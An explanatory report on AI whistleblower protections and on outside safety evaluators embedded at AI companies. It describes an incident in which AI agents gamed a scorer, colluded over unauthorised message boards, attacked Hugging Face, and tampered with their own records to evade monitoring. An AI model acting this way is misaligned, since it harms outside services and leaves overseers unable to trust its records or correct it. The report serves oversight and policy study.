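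In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees. They can report inside the company or go straight to a public authority, and if the employer later penalizes them, it has to prove that it did so for another reason. The European AI Office, which supervises developers of general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who the person is. Anonymity is especially valuable to staff in American offices, because the AI Office can investigate a model sold in Europe but probably can't stop a company from firing someone in the United States.

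The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, violations of federal law or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public. The danger wouldn't have to be illegal, which would address the complaint in the 2024 letter. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

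If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January, supporters will have to reintroduce it. The next Congress may be more receptive. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, and many of their incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate technology companies, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Passing a law is harder than promising hearings, though, and President Trump could veto the bill.

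### An example

Suppose a safety researcher in San Francisco learns that her company's next model will do nearly all its reasoning internally. She fears it could plan to escape human control without anyone noticing, but her managers disagree. She isn't sure she is right, so she describes the design to a friend at a non-profit who knows more about the subject than anyone at her company.

None of these laws would protect her. SB 53 covers employees like her and may cover her concern, but her friend isn't a permitted recipient. Commenting on the OpenAI dismissals, Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, said he knew of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one, Nolan reported.

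What happens to a staff member depends on whom she tells, as the table shows. The table assumes that her concern is serious enough to qualify under each law and, for the EU column, that she works in Europe and suspects a breach of the AI Act.

| Whom she tells | SB 53 | EU rules | US bill, if it passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Protected | Protected | Protected |
| A government authority with responsibility for the matter | Protected | Protected | Protected |
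| An expert at a non-profit | Not protected | Not protected | Not protected |
| The public | Not protected | Only as a last resort or in an emergency | Not protected |

EU law protects her for going public, as a last resort, if she has already reported to an authority and it has taken no appropriate action, normally within three months. She can also go public if she has good reason to think there is an imminent danger to the public, or that an authority would not deal with the problem or protect her from retaliation. A private message to an expert is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure, so she could have less protection for asking one person whether she is right than for telling everyone.

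The assumption about seriousness also matters, because a design that makes a model harder to monitor isn't obviously a "specific and substantial danger". It harms nobody unless the model also misbehaves. She would have a stronger case if her company had promised in its published safety framework to keep its models' reasoning readable. Breaking that promise could violate SB 53, and she could report the violation without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

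Her best choice is probably to see a lawyer before she talks to her friend. Federal law protects people from liability for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or a government official to report a suspected violation of law. A lawyer could help her decide whether the design breaks a rule and write a report to the attorney general. But the lawyer won't know whether the design is dangerous, and the attorney general's staff may not either.

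The main argument for protecting at least some conversations with outside experts is that an employee with a technical worry often needs technical advice before she can tell whether she has anything to report, and the people best able to give it may work elsewhere. If she can't ask them, she may stay silent about a real danger or send the government a false alarm. The argument against is also strong. An outside expert could pass a confidential design to a rival or repeat it carelessly, and a company can't protect its secrets if each employee picks her own experts.

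A law could avoid much of this trouble by protecting disclosures to a short list of organisations that have agreed to keep secrets and are secure enough to do so. The 2024 letter's "independent organisation" could work this way. But the list might not help with design risks. Even Anthropic, which agreed to let METR's staff work inside the company, told its employees not to discuss model architectures with them because of the risk of leaks.

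### Whether staff trust the official channels

A reporting channel helps only if employees know about it and believe that using it won't harm them. There is very little evidence on either point. The leading AI companies don't seem to publish surveys of whether their staff trust these channels, or figures on how many reports they receive and what happens to the people who make them.

The nearest thing to a comparison of how AI companies treat staff who speak out is an index of what the companies disclose. The *AI Safety Index* of July 2025, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, compared seven developers. It found that only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy, and only after press reports about its exit agreements. The dismissals a year later show that such a ranking may be a poor guide to trust, since staff can be afraid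 to use even an excellent published policy, and a company that keeps its policy private can still treat people well.

A company could learn much more by asking its staff anonymously whether they know how to report a danger, whether they would report one, and what they think would happen to them if they did. It could compare the answers of safety staff with everyone else's, and answers from before and after a well-known dismissal. OpenAI could have used such a survey in October to test the claim that its employees had become afraid to speak.

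### The price and its effect on colleagues

The consequences of speaking up vary widely. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares and resigned on his own terms, while Kokotajlo risked losing a fortune but kept it. Aschenbrenner, Korbak, Wang and Balesni lost their jobs and their influence over the work they cared about. Other companies might see such people as brave, but they might also hesitate to hire someone OpenAI has publicly accused of a breach of trust.

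When someone is dismissed, colleagues can't see the true reason, so they have to guess what might happen to them. An unclear rule can stop far more conversations than a strict one. Suppose a researcher has ten useful conversations a year with outside experts, and one of those conversations would break her company's rules. If the rules are clear, she drops only that one. If she can't tell which one it is and thinks having it could get her fired, she may drop all ten.

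The three researchers therefore asked OpenAI to write down how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI has since set some rules for the new assessors. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the rules for at least one assessor prevent employees OpenAI hasn't approved in advance from having a substantive talk with that assessor until the company has been told. This removes some of the uncertainty, but an employee who is afraid of her managers is unlikely to want them to know she has asked to talk.

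Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. Wang feared that staff wouldn't tell auditors what was really going on. Both have a dispute with OpenAI and probably hear mostly from people who sympathise with them, so we don't know how common the fear is. According to thezvi, people still at OpenAI made no public comment on the dismissals. Their silence could reflect fear, loyalty, legal advice or a feeling that they didn't know enough.

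Similar complaints were made well before October. Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on people at OpenAI who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate. He had left by then, but he was describing pressure on ordinary research papers, which affects far more people than a dismissal does.

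Even a large increase in fear may not matter much when many people know about a danger. Suppose ten employees notice a problem and each independently has a 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is about 97%. If fear after a dismissal lowers each person's chance to 10%, the chance of at least one report is still about 65%. But if only two employees know, the same change lowers the chance of a report from 51% to 19%.

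Companies restrict knowledge of their most valuable designs to a small number of people. If one of those designs makes a model dangerous, hardly anyone will be able to object, and each of them will know that a leak inquiry would have very few suspects.

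## Whether outside evaluators can act on what staff know

Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with some of the access that employees have. Their main appeal is that the company can't fire them or pass them over for promotion if they embarrass it, as it can with its own safety researchers. They can hear what staff know, check it against the company's records and publish what they find, so a worried employee doesn't have to leak anything and the public hears from someone who has seen the evidence. But evaluators can see only what the company shows them, and the company doesn't have to invite them back.

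### METR's inquiry at OpenAI

In late July 2026, according to The Decoder, METR said that outsiders investigating an incident like the attack on Hugging Face would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. On 29 July, METR accepted much less from OpenAI. METR's Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, would spend two days at OpenAI's offices.

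*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions that OpenAI agreed to. Most were about the agents, including what they did, why, and whether they worked together or hid their actions. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The investigators could not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, or how well the company had investigated and fixed the problem, so the agreement left out most of the questions that might have embarrassed OpenAI's managers.

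Korbak had complained inside OpenAI that METR would get too little access, and the first visit partly confirmed this. OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice, for four more days, and they eventually had about 1,300 transcripts. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't run the internal research model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack, though OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

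Even if the records had been complete, the investigators couldn't have read them all. A transcript of 2 million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, is roughly 1.5 million words, or 100 hours of reading. Three people working full-time would need more than 20 years to read 1,300 such transcripts. The investigators relied on AI agents for most of the analysis, and found them error-prone and too ready to accept the attacking agents' point of view. The agents doing the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

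OpenAI had already told a security conference that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. Wijk and colleagues worked out in detail how and why the agents used one of these boards. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI had given them hacking exercises, some of which were impossible. Within hours the agents had found a way to calculate the answers, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had never switched on that check, so the answers they already had would have been enough.

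The most worrying finding for safety staff was that the agents tampered with their own records. At least a fifth showed clear interest in doing so, and in about 7% of the transcripts agents disguised some of the commands they ran, although the investigators saw only small experiments. Safety staff who monitor a model by reading its records need to know this is possible.

It is hard to say how much of this the public would have learned without METR, because OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) appeared on the same day as METR's report, 26 August, and drew partly on the outsiders' work. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the METR report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. But the investigators were able to state that, apart from the redactions they described, nothing important to their conclusions was missing, and OpenAI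 could not have vouched for its own redactions in this way.

The investigators accepted no payment, but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They also admitted that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but an evaluator who wants to be invited back is under some of the same pressure as an employee who wants to stay credible.

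### From the pledges to the agreements

In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and on 12 September Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and give them "employee-like access". After OpenAI dismissed Korbak and colleagues, they worried that the company would use their case as a reason to stop working with METR or to give auditors much less access. The work with METR continued. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, according to a 22 October report in METR's *Updates*.

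In negotiations, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters report published by CNA. The report says Anthropic became more open as the talks went on. On 14 October, METR proposed that companies allow private interviews with staff and prompt publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access.

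Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR is the only evaluator with this access. Anthropic is setting up two lower tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest one do narrow reviews and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in the lowest tier.

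OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR, they are Apollo Research, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers; Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that examines how models behave; and Goodfire, a company that studies models' inner workings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms of their respective agreements. The terms for METR and Goodfire are much less clear. The table compares these agreements with the summer inquiry.

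| Evaluator | Scope | Length | Access to staff | Publication | Redactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, summer | Seven questions about the Hugging Face attack | Six days | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Public report | Any non-public information; investigators could say whether it mattered |
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Unclear | Staff may share information much as they would with colleagues | Anthropic can't block it | Narrow categories, which METR can dispute in public |
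| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert their own or their successors' safeguards | Four months | People OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Two reports, with limits on what staff say | Confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | Researchers who can explain the tests | Its own report, without results on internal-only models | Non-public information; Transluce can say whether this affected its conclusions |
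| METR at OpenAI, autumn | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Finding and correcting faults inside models during training | Unclear | Works with OpenAI's researchers | Some findings | Unclear |

Anthropic's agreement with METR is the broadest, but METR can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Because architecture is excluded, an employee worried about a planned design that hid most of a model's reasoning could not discuss it with METR. Korbak and Balesni wanted to discuss this kind of danger with outsiders.

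Transluce can't publish anything about OpenAI's internal-only models. An internal-only model was responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack, and if Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar model, it couldn't tell the public. It could tell OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which will receive a full, unredacted report. This may be the most useful part of the agreement for safety staff, because the committee's directors usually depend on executives for information. The directors can also halt a release, which evaluators can't do.

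The pilots may also be too slow to keep up with model releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra less than eleven weeks after GPT-6 Astra. At that pace, OpenAI could replace the model Apollo is studying before Apollo reports on it.

### What an evaluator may repeat

Apollo can't publish what OpenAI's employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions, according to the terms quoted by thezvi.

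There is a reasonable case for this rule. An employee may be mistaken or know only half the story, and a published accusation is hard to take back. A formal statement from OpenAI is also better evidence than an informal remark, because the company would look very bad if the statement turned out to be false. A tip can still be useful even if Apollo can't quote it. Apollo has access to training records and to versions of models saved during training, so an employee who tells it which week to look at may save it a month of searching.

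The rule works less well for facts that leave no record, such as a manager telling a team not to run a test. Apollo's readers would then learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something. How much they can infer from a refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses for innocent reasons. Suppose staff tell Apollo ten things it can't check, five harmless and five embarrassing to the company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm four of the embarrassing facts and one of the harmless ones, 80% of its refusals involve something embarrassing. If it refuses to confirm four of each, the figure falls to 50%, the same as among all ten facts, so readers can't infer anything from a refusal about whether the fact is embarrassing. Frequent appeals to confidentiality would therefore protect OpenAI even if Apollo reported every refusal.

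Asking for an attestation may also expose the source. If only three of the approved employees know about a failed test, OpenAI's managers will have few people to suspect when Apollo asks them to confirm it. Their permission to talk to Apollo should protect these employees, but it may not be enough, since Korbak also says that talking to METR was his job.

OpenAI's choice of whom Apollo may interview could matter even more. Suppose 100 researchers work on a model, and five of them know about a serious problem and would describe it if an evaluator asked. An evaluator who interviewed nine researchers at random would have about a 38% chance of meeting at least one of the five. If the company chose the nine and left those five out, the chance would be zero, even if the company didn't know about the problem.

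Evaluators would do better still if staff could come to them. But an employee who isn't on the approved list can't do this privately, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. This discourages staff from coming forward, which, as with reports inside a company, does the most damage when only a few people know about a problem.

OpenAI told NPR, the US public radio network, that evaluators can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, Boise State Public Radio reported. This helps evaluators who already know whom to ask for. Anthropic limits what its staff can discuss with METR more than it limits who can talk to METR. It encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An Anthropic employee can raise most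 concerns with METR without being on a list.

### Whether OpenAI kept Altman's promise

OpenAI's critics mostly welcomed the agreements but said they weren't what Altman had promised. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as Thezvi, complained that the pilots were short, that assessors couldn't read the company's Slack messages, and that OpenAI limited whom they could talk to. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy lawyer, called METR's task extremely narrow but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step. The three dismissed researchers argued that the arrangement made it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wanted to. They have their own dispute with the company, but Transluce, which doesn't, also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

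According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's task was narrower than the broad survey of misbehaviour METR had proposed. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI in a separate matter. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. It can choose its own priorities and experiments at OpenAI, but only within one training run and with the access the two sides agree on.

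Evaluators lose important information when they can't read staff's Slack messages. Boise State Public Radio reported that Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, said staff help evaluators find their blind spots. A final safety report might list a model as having passed, even though Slack messages show that two testers objected and a manager told them there was no time. An evaluator who sees only the report wouldn't know to ask about the objections.

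OpenAI says that it wants to balance deep access with security and confidentiality, and that the industry has no standard yet for embedded assessments. It expects to expand its relationships with outside evaluators over time. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavourable. Apollo may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI is keeping that promise, since it can't see the information OpenAI withholds.

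The security worry is legitimate. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and had later probed its systems, though METR believed they had not reached anything sensitive. Company messages also contain product plans and private information that no safety evaluator needs. OpenAI is admitting four organisations at once, and each adds some risk of a leak.

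Anthropic has valuable secrets too, but it gave METR much broader access a month earlier. Security may explain why OpenAI was more cautious, but not why Altman promised employee-like access before working out whether the company could provide it. ITPro reports that OpenAI linked its programme to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement it signed with five other companies in September. The accord calls for independent assessments, which OpenAI can allow without giving anyone an employee's access. Mowshowitz took the company's silence about Altman's stronger pledge as a sign of retreat.

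The limits also make a good result less reassuring. Nightingale's researchers said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Apollo needs only one well-documented case to show that a model tried to undermine its safeguards, but if it finds none, its conclusion covers only the models and periods that OpenAI agreed to show it.

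### Who checks whether companies follow their own rules

An evaluator can study a model closely without finding out whether the company broke its own safety rules. To check that, she would need to know which reviews the rules required, whether they happened before the release, what the reviewers recommended, and what executives did with the advice. She would also need to talk to the people who objected.

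None of OpenAI's four assessors has this job, as thezvi points out. Apollo and METR are looking for misbehaviour by models, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's tests. Transluce and OpenAI plan a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, which may come closer because it would cover how test results inform release decisions. They haven't settled the details.

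METR's agreement with Anthropic comes closest, because METR can publish its own assessments of the company's practices and incidents as well as its models. In 2025, METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report using internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. In October and November 2026, it published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's latest risk report, on misaligned models in high-stakes settings and on the automation of AI research. Such reviews mainly test whether the company's argument about risk is sound. METR could now also check whether Anthropic did what its policy required, but it hasn't yet published such an assessment.

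Illinois will require audits from 2028. Until then, a safety employee at OpenAI who thinks the company skipped a required review can report it internally or to the authorities, but no embedded evaluator there has the job of checking whether she is right.
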